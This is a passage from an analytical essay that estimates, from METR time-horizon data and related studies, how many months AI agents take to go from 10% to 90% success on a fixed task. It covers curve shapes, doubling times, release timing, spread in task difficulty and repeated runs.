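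Flexible curves also benefit from sharing a shape across agents. METR fitted each agent with its own spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data, and these splines did not beat the logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because the splines were separate. Their own flexible curve has one shape for all agents, and it predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope logistic. With a shared shape, a better agent gains the same log-odds on every task, however the curve bends, so at any given date the log-odds of success rise at the same speed on all tasks. The bends still affect how a gain in ability translates into hours of horizon.

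The fitting procedure can also change the slope, even when the type of curve stays the same. Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. GPT-5's published horizons on the original tasks date from before the correction and imply a slope of 0.57 per doubling. Zhao, using a different procedure on the same task suite, finds 0.77 per doubling (1.11 per natural-log unit), which would shorten the interval from 28 months to 21. The penalty may explain part of the difference.

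### High reliability

METR's agents have many results near the middle of their success curves, so any reasonable curve crosses 50% at about the same task length. If the curve also keeps its shape as agents improve, the horizon at every success rate has the same doubling time, whichever curve is correct. But a forecast for a high success rate also depends on the distance along the curve from 50% to that rate, which the data constrain only weakly.

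To see how much the shape matters, we can draw three curves for an agent whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. All three pass exactly through both horizons.

| Curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons | 10% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 23 months | 14 months | 31 months |
| Logistic | 26 months | 13 months | 28 months |
| Cauchy | 37 months | 19 months | 193 months |

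The Weibull and logistic curves give times from 50% to 90% success that differ by less than a month. The Cauchy is an extreme case, and it was not among the curves that METR found to predict about as well as the usual logistic. It still shows how little an 80% horizon restricts what happens at 99%.

Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao summarises, draws the same distinction. It concludes that the choice between the constant-hazard, step-by-step and logistic accounts barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar argues that the three accounts describe the same data at different levels, and that researchers should run each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of success rates across tasks.

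Ord gives a larger gap between the two main candidates than the table does. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, so at the recent pace the two curves' predicted dates for 99% success would be about 16 months apart.

### A rule for choosing

The logistic curve with one slope for all agents is a good default for the interval between 10 and 90 percent. Of the curves METR compared, it predicted unseen results best. It also gives a simple formula for the interval, which the more accurate flexible curves do not. A Weibull curve through the same published horizons is a useful check. If the two results differ by only a few months, as they do above, the choice of curve matters less than the slope.

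The constant-hazard figure of 16 months suits a task made of many similar steps where mistakes can't be corrected, such as copying thousands of records by hand when one error spoils the result. Most long software tasks are different because an agent can test its work and fix it. Above about 95% success, a single date is misleading, so a forecast should give the dates from both the logistic and Weibull curves.

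A shared slope is an assumption about the future as well as the past. Suppose that the agents that first reach 10% on a task have a slope of β₁ and the agents that first reach 90% have a slope of β₂. The horizon of the earlier agents is then ln 9/β₁ doublings below the task's length, and the horizon of the later agents is ln 9/β₂ doublings above it. The number of doublings between them is

ln 9/β₁ + ln 9/β₂

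where ln 9 is 2.197. With equal slopes, this is the familiar 4.39/β. If the slope flattens from 0.6 to 0.4, the transition takes 9.2 doublings, or 33 months at D = 3.6. If it steepens from 0.6 to 1, it takes 5.9 doublings, or 21 months. The slopes of the agents in between don't matter. Averaging the two slopes first gives too short an answer when they are far apart: slopes of 0.4 and 1 require 7.7 doublings, but their average of 0.7 would suggest 6.3.

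Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41 could be an early sign of flattening, but it is more likely noise, because the shared slope did well in METR's test. If slopes were steadily flattening, 80% horizons would also grow more slowly than 50% horizons, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar.

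## Choosing the speed of the trend

With a slope of 0.6, going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 7.3 doublings of the time horizon, so each extra month of doubling time adds 7.3 months to the interval. Published doubling times for software tasks range from less than three months to seven months.

### Published doubling times

In its January 2026 update, METR fitted the trend over three periods and on two task suites. The table gives its results in months instead of days, along with the 10–90 interval for a slope of 0.6. The ranges in parentheses are calculated from METR's confidence intervals, which it did not give for the trends since 2024.

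| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time in days | In months | 10–90 interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 (162–223) | 6.4 | 47 (39–54) |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 (129–211) | 5.4 | 40 (31–51) |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 (107–161) | 4.3 | 31 (26–39) |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 | 3.6 | 26 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 | 2.9 | 21 |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on version 1.1. When it combined their old time horizons with the new ones, the trend since 2019 still showed horizons doubling every 196 days. METR rounds this up to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.

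The 3.6-month doubling time in the worked case is the newer figure, from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The leading model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in a year or slightly less, which gives a doubling time of four months or slightly less. This is a rough check because the two horizons come from different task suites. It supports a doubling time of around four months but can't confirm the 3.6 exactly.

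The new doubling time falls between the two January estimates on version 1.1, which were 2.9 months for the trend since 2024 and 4.3 months for the trend since 2023. It therefore doesn't show that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the spread in doubling times comes from the choice of period. On the original tasks, moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, while changing the task suite for a given period cuts it by only a fifth. A fit from 2019 gives a lot of weight to years when horizons grew slowly. A fit to recent models avoids this but has few data points. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent forum post from early 2026, notes that METR had only six models to go on when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. The post puts the doubling time at four months for models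 from 2024 and 2025, and at three months for those from 2025 alone.

Estimates for a single year are especially unstable. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report of March 2025 suggested a doubling time of three to five months for 2024, which corresponds to a 10–90 interval of 22 to 37 months. Five months later, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024, which gives an interval of 45 months, and about 135 days for 2025 up to August, which gives 32 months.

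The mix of tasks also matters, because a new suite can move the estimated horizons of old and new models in opposite directions. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 21 months after a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Their horizons are 4.0 doublings apart on the original tasks, a doubling time of 5.2 months, and 5.9 doublings apart on version 1.1, a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR notes that the faster trend on version 1.1 falls within the confidence interval of the slower one. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites have 155 tasks in common, including revised ones.

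Some of the difference is a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight growth curves to earlier models and compared how well each predicted later ones. It used four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on all of them except WeirdML V2. Across those three, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

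Fitting a single line across a one-off jump in the horizon can make the trend look faster than it is. Suppose the horizon doubles every five months throughout a two-year window, but a new training method also adds a jump worth two doublings. The horizon then doubles 6.8 times in 24 months, so the doubling time appears to be 3.5 months. Anyone who projects that rate over the next two years is assuming another jump of the same size.

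The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can train models on the result. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, though WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The recent pace is therefore a better guide to tasks that a program can check, like the eight-hour CUDA task, than to work that needs a human judge.

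### When the doubling time itself changes

If the pace is changing, no single value of D will do. Suppose that the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

10–90 interval = D · (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), with n = 4.39/β

In the worked case, n is 7.3 and D is 3.6 months when the best agents reach 10% success. The interval is 26 months if the doubling time stays constant, 19 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), and 36 months if each takes 10% longer (r = 1.1).

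| Change with each doubling | Doubling time when agents reach 90% | 10–90 interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 0.7 months | 14 months |
| 10% shorter | 1.7 months | 19 months |
| None | 3.6 months | 26 months |
| 10% longer | 7.2 months | 36 months |
| 20% longer | 13.7 months | 50 months |

The 10% slowdown brings the doubling time back to about seven months by the end of the transition, so it's a reasonable model of a gradual return to the old trend. Changing the speed also makes the two halves of the transition unequal. With the 10% speed-up, going from 10% to 50% takes 11.5 months and from 50% to 90% takes about 8. With the slowdown, the two halves take 15 and 21 months.

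When the doubling time changes, the interval also depends on task length. Agents reach 10% success on a 32-hour task two doublings later than on an eight-hour task, and by then the pace is different. The interval for the 32-hour task is 16 months under the speed-up and 44 under the slowdown, compared with 19 and 36 for the eight-hour task. For a task that agents can't yet do 10% of the time, D has to be the doubling time expected when they reach 10%.

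If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for a year and then suddenly slows to doubling every seven months, the first year produces 3.3 doublings and the remaining 4.0 take 28 months, for a total of 40 months. If the doubling time instead halves after the first year, the total is 19 months. On any path, each month contributes 1/D of a doubling, where D is the doubling time in months at that point, and the transition ends when the sum reaches 7.3.

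The speed-up formula can't hold indefinitely, because with r at 0.9 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into the first 36 months.

### Growth shapes that the data cannot separate

Past horizons might be expected to show whether the pace is constant. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested this with an item-response model, the kind of statistical model used to score exams, which estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Moss let ability grow over time in four ways:

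- linearly, which means a constant doubling time
- quadratically, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking
- as a power law, which allows either a speed-up or a slowdown
- along an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling

All four predict the success rates in the version 1.1 data with almost the same accuracy, but their forecasts differ a great deal. The next table gives Moss's average dates for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with AI that can automate coding. The two horizons are 10.6 doublings apart, so dividing the time between the dates by 10.6 gives the average doubling time, which in turn gives the 10–90 interval at a slope of 0.6.

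| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years | Average doubling time between them | 10–90 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | 4.4 months | 32 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 2.7 months | 20 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | 2.4 months | 17 months |

The S-curve almost never reaches either length. If it is right, success on a long enough task could stall somewhere between 10% and 90%.

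For the linear case, Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. Moss thinks even the wider date ranges are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact. The power-law fit did not support growth slower than exponential. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite on some date, but could not estimate that date from the data.

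METR fits an exponential because, on models from 2019 to March 2025, it matched the horizons much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve, because horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, small differences produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This supports an exponential as a summary of the past but doesn't rule out Moss's milder alternatives.

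Small changes in pace add up more the longer a forecast runs. In Moss's table, the linear and quadratic dates differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, ten years contain 33 doublings. Those 33 would take about three years if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 69 years if each took 10% longer. The same two assumptions would change the 26-month interval only to 19 or 36 months.

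The interval is also a difference between two dates, so an error that shifts both dates equally doesn't change it. If every horizon is estimated at twice its true length, for example, the 10% and 90% dates both move earlier by the same amount. Errors in the human times mostly have this effect, which is why they affect horizons more than doubling times. But this helps only for transitions that are under way or about to start. The interval for a task that agents will first attempt with any success in 2030 depends on the pace in 2030, and a forecast of that pace is as uncertain as any other long-range forecast.

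### Slowdown or acceleration

The main argument for a slowdown is that developers cannot keep scaling up training as quickly as they have. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on the results of its own attempts at tasks. They could increase the computing power for this step very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. The post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027 and bring back the seven-month doubling time. It adds that further scaling of computing power after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. It also cites Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each task, another source of growth that would soon run out.

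The slowdown predicted in the post has not appeared so far, since the doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is about the pace that was supposed to end. The slowdown could still come during a transition that starts now and lasts 26 months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work is already slower than the charts suggest. Naam compares a horizon extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours for September 2026. The companies' figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). A shorter horizon alone would delay the start of the transition from 10 to 90 percent success without lengthening it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more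 slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. If that continued, the transition would take longer on messy internal work. Four months is little more than one doubling time, however, so the evidence for slower growth is much weaker than the evidence for a shorter horizon.

People who expect acceleration mostly point to AI systems speeding up AI research. In November 2026, METR reported on a study it had carried out with access to Anthropic's internal information. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought that AI probably caused much of the change but had no decisive evidence. An equal acceleration in time horizons would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 2.3 and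 the 10-to-90 percent interval from 31 months to 17. METR's public measurements show a slower trend than that. The cause matters for forecasting, because a gain from AI-assisted research might keep growing while a gain from extra computing power might not. Outsiders can't easily judge the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

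Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason to expect longer horizons. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long project can be split into parts with a written plan, and multi-year projects nearly always are split this way. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that no plan fully captures.

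Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were first too low and then too high. In January, when the leading horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of one work week, or about 40 hours, for November, which is around the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March estimate.

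For a checkable software task that agents are just beginning to complete, 3.6 months is the most defensible doubling time. With the two version 1.1 estimates, 2.9 and 4.3 months, going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 21 to 31 months. For readers convinced by the argument about reinforcement learning, the calculation for a sudden slowdown is more appropriate. It gives 40 months if the slowdown comes after a year.

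### What a doubling of the horizon buys

The calculation so far assumes that each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success. That can't be true at every task length if difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, as Nguyen and Fithian found.

On the flat stretch, an agent that can do a 3-minute task is nearly able to do a 30-minute one, so a small gain in ability moves its horizon a long way. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain in ability. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units of log-odds per doubling of task length on the flat stretch and by 0.7 above it. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes then gains 0.33 units on every task, which raises a 50% success rate to 58%. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 2.3 units and raises a 50% success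 rate to 91%.

A fast doubling time measured while agents are crossing the flat stretch would thus overstate how quickly they improve on any one task. METR's trend since 2023 mostly avoids this problem, even though agents of the GPT-4 era were in that range. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of the systems' underlying abilities to match METR's chart, the two were almost identical. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, so its published horizons follow ability more closely than they follow true task length. Since a fixed task's log-odds rise with ability, METR's doubling time and METR's slope should be used together in the interval formula. Horizons corrected for the flat stretch would need a different slope at each length.

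For the strongest systems, the straight line and the more flexible curves nearly coincide. The transition on the eight-hour CUDA task runs from a horizon of 38 minutes, just above the flat stretch, to one of 101 hours, but METR's longest tasks in these data take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that length. If longer tasks are hardly more difficult, as Cotra's argument about dividing up work would suggest, horizons could rise much faster without agents improving any faster on a task of fixed length.

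### Progress arrives with releases

The trend line rises every day, but the success rate of the best public agents changes only when someone releases a better model or scaffold. The January update includes 11 models that set a new record between March 2023 and November 2025, or about one every three months. At the worked case's pace, three months of progress adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success, or about 12 percentage points near the middle of the curve. The best success rate on a task may therefore jump from 45% to 57% without any model scoring 50%.

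If the trend line crosses a threshold just after a release, no released agent reaches that threshold until the next release. With releases every three months, each end of the interval can be up to three months late. Both ends are late by the same amount on average, so the expected interval doesn't change, but a single interval can be up to three months too long or too short. The average error, in either direction, is about one month. Real releases are less regular, and the improvement from one to the next varies in size.

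Comparing two releases is also a poor way to measure pace. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, which suggests a doubling every two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could have been anything from almost nothing to 3.7 doublings.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every release. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Someone who relies on its results may therefore mistake a later release for the first to pass a threshold.

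More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. On average, the best public model is half a release gap behind the underlying trend. If the gap shrinks from six months to two, the average lag falls from three months to one, so public models gain two months on the trend even if research doesn't speed up. If this happened during a 10–90 transition, the interval would be only about two months shorter. Epoch AI checked for this effect by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases instead of holding the score flat until the next one, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

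## From an average over many tasks to one fixed task

The slope of 0.6 behind the 26-month estimate comes from curves that METR fits to many tasks at once. The success rate on a single task can rise much faster than these pooled curves suggest, in which case going from 10 to 90 percent takes much less than 26 months.

Imagine 20 eight-hour tasks on which an agent succeeds in 50% of its runs overall. It might succeed half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on ten and always fail on the other ten. The pooled rate and the fitted curve are the same either way. In the second case, though, the success rate on each task is either 0% or 100%. Better agents would then raise the pooled rate by mastering one task after another, with the success rate on each rising almost at once.

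Real agents fall between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only 3% of the tasks, rather than the two-thirds observed.

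Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a system's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while the usual fitted curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. The prediction is as high as 60% because agents nearly always pass tasks far below their horizon and nearly always fail tasks far above it.

### Why unequal difficulty flattens the pooled curve

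The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an agent. Some eight-hour tasks are as hard for an agent as a typical two-hour task, and others are as hard as a typical 32-hour task. Suppose there are three eight-hour tasks, each with its own slope of 0.85, and the agents' horizon grows from 8 hours to 32.

| An eight-hour task that is as hard as a typical task of | Success rate at an 8-hour horizon | Success rate at a 32-hour horizon |
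|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 85% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 85% |
| 32 hours | 15% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 50% | 77% |

The log-odds of success rise by 1.7 on every task, but the average success rate goes from 50% to 77%, a gain of only 1.2 in log-odds. Over two doublings of the horizon, the pooled slope is 0.61 per doubling instead of 0.85. The average rises more slowly because at any moment some tasks are near 0% or 100%, where the same gain in log-odds adds little to the success rate.

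If difficulty varies around its average in a bell curve, there is a simple approximation for the flattening:

β pooled ≈ β task / √(1 + 0.346 · β task² · s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length, measured in doublings of length. The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with the very similar cumulative normal curve, which makes the average easy to calculate. Nguyen and Fithian do the same averaging numerically in one of their models, where each task has its own difficulty. Solving for the slope of a single task gives

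β task ≈ β pooled / √(1 − 0.346 · β pooled² · s²)

If s is 2, about two-thirds of tasks are between a quarter as hard and four times as hard as you would expect from their length. A pooled slope of 0.6 then implies a slope of 0.85 for a single task. At that slope, going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 5.2 doublings, or 19 months at D = 3.6, compared with 26 months at the pooled slope.

| Spread of difficulty, s (doublings) | Slope of a single task | 10–90 interval |
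|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 26 months |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.85 | 19 months |
| 2.5 | 1.27 | 12 months |
| 2.7 | 1.98 | 8 months |

A spread of one doubling barely shortens the interval, but increasing the spread from 2 to 2.7 doublings cuts the interval by more than half. The formula breaks down at 2.83 doublings, where differences between tasks account for the whole slope of the pooled curve and success on each task would jump instantly from 0 to 100 percent.

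The GPT-5 example suggests a spread near the top of this range. With an s of 2, an agent would succeed in all six runs on only about 14% of tasks near its horizon, compared with roughly a third in the example. To get a third, the log-odds of success must vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 5. With a pooled slope of 0.6, that means an s of 2.7 and a slope of 1.9 for a single task, so the 10–90 interval is about 8 months. If METR gave each task eight runs, as it typically did in the original study, the interval is 7 months. These figures are rough because METR describes the thirds only as approximate, but they show that the interval could plausibly be shorter than 19 months.

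The 26-month figure still applies to an untried eight-hour task, because nobody knows yet whether the task is easy or hard for its length. With an s of 2, agents could easily reach 50% on it seven months earlier or later than on a typical task. The pooled curve includes this uncertainty about timing as well as the rise in success on the task itself. Once repeated runs show that agents succeed on the task 10% of the time, most of the uncertainty about its difficulty is gone, and the steeper curve applies.

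### Typical and marginal success rates

Moss's item-response model also gives each task its own difficulty, and Moss distinguishes between two success rates. The typical rate is an agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal rate is its expected chance on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50%, where easy and hard tasks balance out. At 80%, hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, so the 80% horizon is shorter when measured by the marginal rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute, compared with the 15 minutes METR had published.

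Moss took METR's figures to be roughly typical rates, which would mean that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long for anyone interested in a random task. METR staff disagreed in the comments. They considered the horizons closer to marginal because METR's curve counts every run on every task near a given length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty. Moss accepted that the figures are not typical rates but doubted that they are marginal rates.

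For one recent AI model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the METR staff compared three estimates of the 80% horizon: 110 minutes from Moss's typical rate, 42 minutes from METR's fit and 5 minutes from Moss's marginal rate. With a 50% horizon of about five hours, an 80% horizon of 5 minutes implies a slope of 0.23. Direct fits to METR's runs give slopes of around 0.6, so Moss's marginal curve looks too flat. A statistician who works with METR had built a statistical model similar to Moss's, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's marginal horizon was so short because many task lengths are only experts' guesses, and errors in those guesses look like differences in difficulty.

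A forecast for one fixed task needs the typical curve. Using the shortcut from published horizons, a 50% horizon of five hours and a typical 80% horizon of 110 minutes give a slope of 0.96 and an interval of 17 months. With METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes, the interval is 32 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes also give 17 months. Both 17-month results are approximate because they combine Moss's 80% horizons with METR's 50% horizons. METR staff also expected steeper slopes from a model that accounted for noisy human times and differences in difficulty.

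### What repeated runs reveal

Unequal difficulty also hides how an agent fails within a task. Suppose the hazard is constant on every task in a pool, but half the tasks have a half-life, in Ord's sense, of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Pooled success falls from 100% to 45% over the first four hours of task length, a loss of more than half. Over the next four hours it falls from 45% to 36%, a loss of about a fifth. The hazard seems to decline because the successes that remain after four hours are mostly on the easier tasks.

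Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any pooled logistic curve with a slope of at most 1 per natural-log unit (0.69 per doubling) is consistent with every task having a constant hazard, but also with rising or falling hazards, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a κ of 0.53, although each task on its own would have a κ of 1.

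Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. In Zhao's model, an agent succeeds on a particular task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z · (t/a)^k)

where Z is the task's difficulty, a is a time scale that is longer for better agents, and k is the shape of the single-task curve. Two independent runs both succeed with probability p², which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would also double it. So the pooled curve for "two runs out of two" is the ordinary pooled curve moved 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks.

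If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the curve shifts by one doubling, because doing a task twice is as risky as doing a task twice as long. If the agent always or never succeeds on each task, two successes are as likely as one and the curve doesn't shift. The more that runs of the same task agree, the smaller the shift and the steeper the single-task curve. Estimating the shift takes at least two runs per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study that ran 500 tasks ten times each, finds that papers too often rely on one run and too rarely state how many they used.

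Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of data on individual runs. The releases contain about 42,000 runs on the original suite and 24,000 on version 1.1. For models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, the median 1/k was 0.39 on the original suite and 0.52 on version 1.1.

Zhao does not convert these values to calendar time. The single-task curve is a Weibull curve with k in place of κ, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.45/k doublings. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying this formula to Zhao's medians, with D = 3.6 months.

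| Models and tasks | Median 1/k | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 leading models, original suite | 0.39 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 10 leading models, version 1.1 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 8 |
| All 20 models, version 1.1 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 11 |
| All 20 models, only tasks that people completed and timed | 0.78 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 13 models, only tasks with estimated lengths | 0.98 | 4.4 | 16 |

The 8-month estimate for leading models on version 1.1 matches the estimate from GPT-5's thirds. Both rely on agreement between runs, so the match shows that the choice of curve matters little here, but it doesn't confirm that the estimate is right. Estimates for single models are much less certain. GPT-5's 1/k on the original suite is 0.27, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48, which corresponds to 4 months, with a range of 2 to 8. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 9 months, with a range of 5 to 15.

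Even without repeated runs, Zhao's model sets an upper limit on the interval. A pooled logistic curve can arise only if k is at least the pooled slope per natural-log unit. For a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that minimum is 0.87, which gives an interval of at most 18.5 months. This limit depends on single-task curves having the Weibull form. If they are logistic and all tasks of the same length are equally hard, the full 26 months is still possible.

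### How far to trust Zhao's estimates

Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account. Runs launched together may violate this because they share servers and settings, so a fault that ruins one may ruin all of them. Their outcomes would then match more often than the task's difficulty alone would explain, and the estimate of 1/k would be too small. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches launched at least an hour apart. The estimates hardly changed for the five leading models on the original suite. On version 1.1, only five of the ten leading models had enough such pairs. Comparing separate batches also can't remove the effect of a fault that affects all of them.

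The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that METR didn't choose which tasks to rerun based on the results. The outcomes alone can't confirm either assumption. Random error in human times would make 1/k look larger than it is, so correcting for it would shorten the interval further.

The results also change with the source of the task lengths, which is a clearer reason for caution. On version 1.1, nine of the ten leading models have a 95% interval for 1/k that lies entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed and timed, none did. The 12-month figure is therefore useful to compare with the 6- and 8-month figures, although it also covers older and weaker models. No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, so the data do not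 support a hazard that falls within tasks.

A k above 1 could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, for instance because early errors cause later ones. It could also mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, such as its first hour, first two hours and first four hours.

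The interval depends more on another assumption, that doubling an agent's horizon has the same effect on success as halving the task's length. The conversion to months needs this assumption because Zhao's k measures how one agent's success changes with task length, not how success on one task changes from one agent to the next. The assumption holds only if a task that is unusually hard for today's agent is just as unusually hard for its successors.

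### Blind spots that change with each release

GPT-5 may have failed repeatedly on a third of the tasks near its horizon because those tasks are hard for every agent. If so, agents will solve them one by one as they improve. Or GPT-5 may have specific weaknesses, such as a software library it uses incorrectly, that another model of equal ability would not share. Six runs by one model are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

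If each new model failed on an unrelated set of tasks, success on a given task could go from 0% to 100% with one model and back to 0% with the next. The first agent to reach 10% might then also be the first to reach 90%, which would make the interval zero under a literal reading of the definition. But the next model's chance of success, estimated before its release, would still follow the pooled curve and take 26 months to rise from 10% to 90%.

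In practice, some of the difference between tasks probably persists and some changes with each model. The next table splits the variance between tasks that GPT-5's results imply into a part that stays with the task and a part that is drawn again at random for each model. The interval is how long the next model's expected success rate on the task takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

| Share of the variance that stays with the task | 10–90 interval |
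|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months |
| 90% | 11 months |
| 75% | 15 months |
| 50% | 20 months |
| 0% | 26 months |

A small change between models is enough to undo much of the shortening. If a tenth of the variance is new with each release, the interval is already 11 months, and if half is new, the interval is about the same as in the worked case with an s of 2.

There is evidence for both kinds of difference. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest because the models' results are correlated, as one would expect if the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Yet Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a difficulty shared by all systems and still needed an extra term for agreement between runs. They explain that ability and difficulty don't fully describe how a particular system does on a particular task. METR also reports that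 one RE-Bench task went from 0% to 100% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but either kind of difference could explain a jump like this on a single task.

Moss's typical curve is useful here because the model behind it estimates each task's difficulty from all agents' results. A weakness that only one agent has barely raises a task's estimated difficulty, so the 17-month interval mostly reflects differences between tasks that persist from one agent to the next. In the table, 17 months corresponds to between half and three-quarters of the variance staying with the task.

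Agreement between runs also depends on the benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of single runs. It solved 44 tasks every time, 77 never, and the other 386, about three-quarters, only some of the time. More runs give more chances for disagreement, but even allowing for that, the log-odds vary between tasks by only about 2.7, roughly half the figure for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. If software tasks had this smaller spread and a pooled slope of 0.6, agents would take 14 months to go from 10 to 90 percent success.

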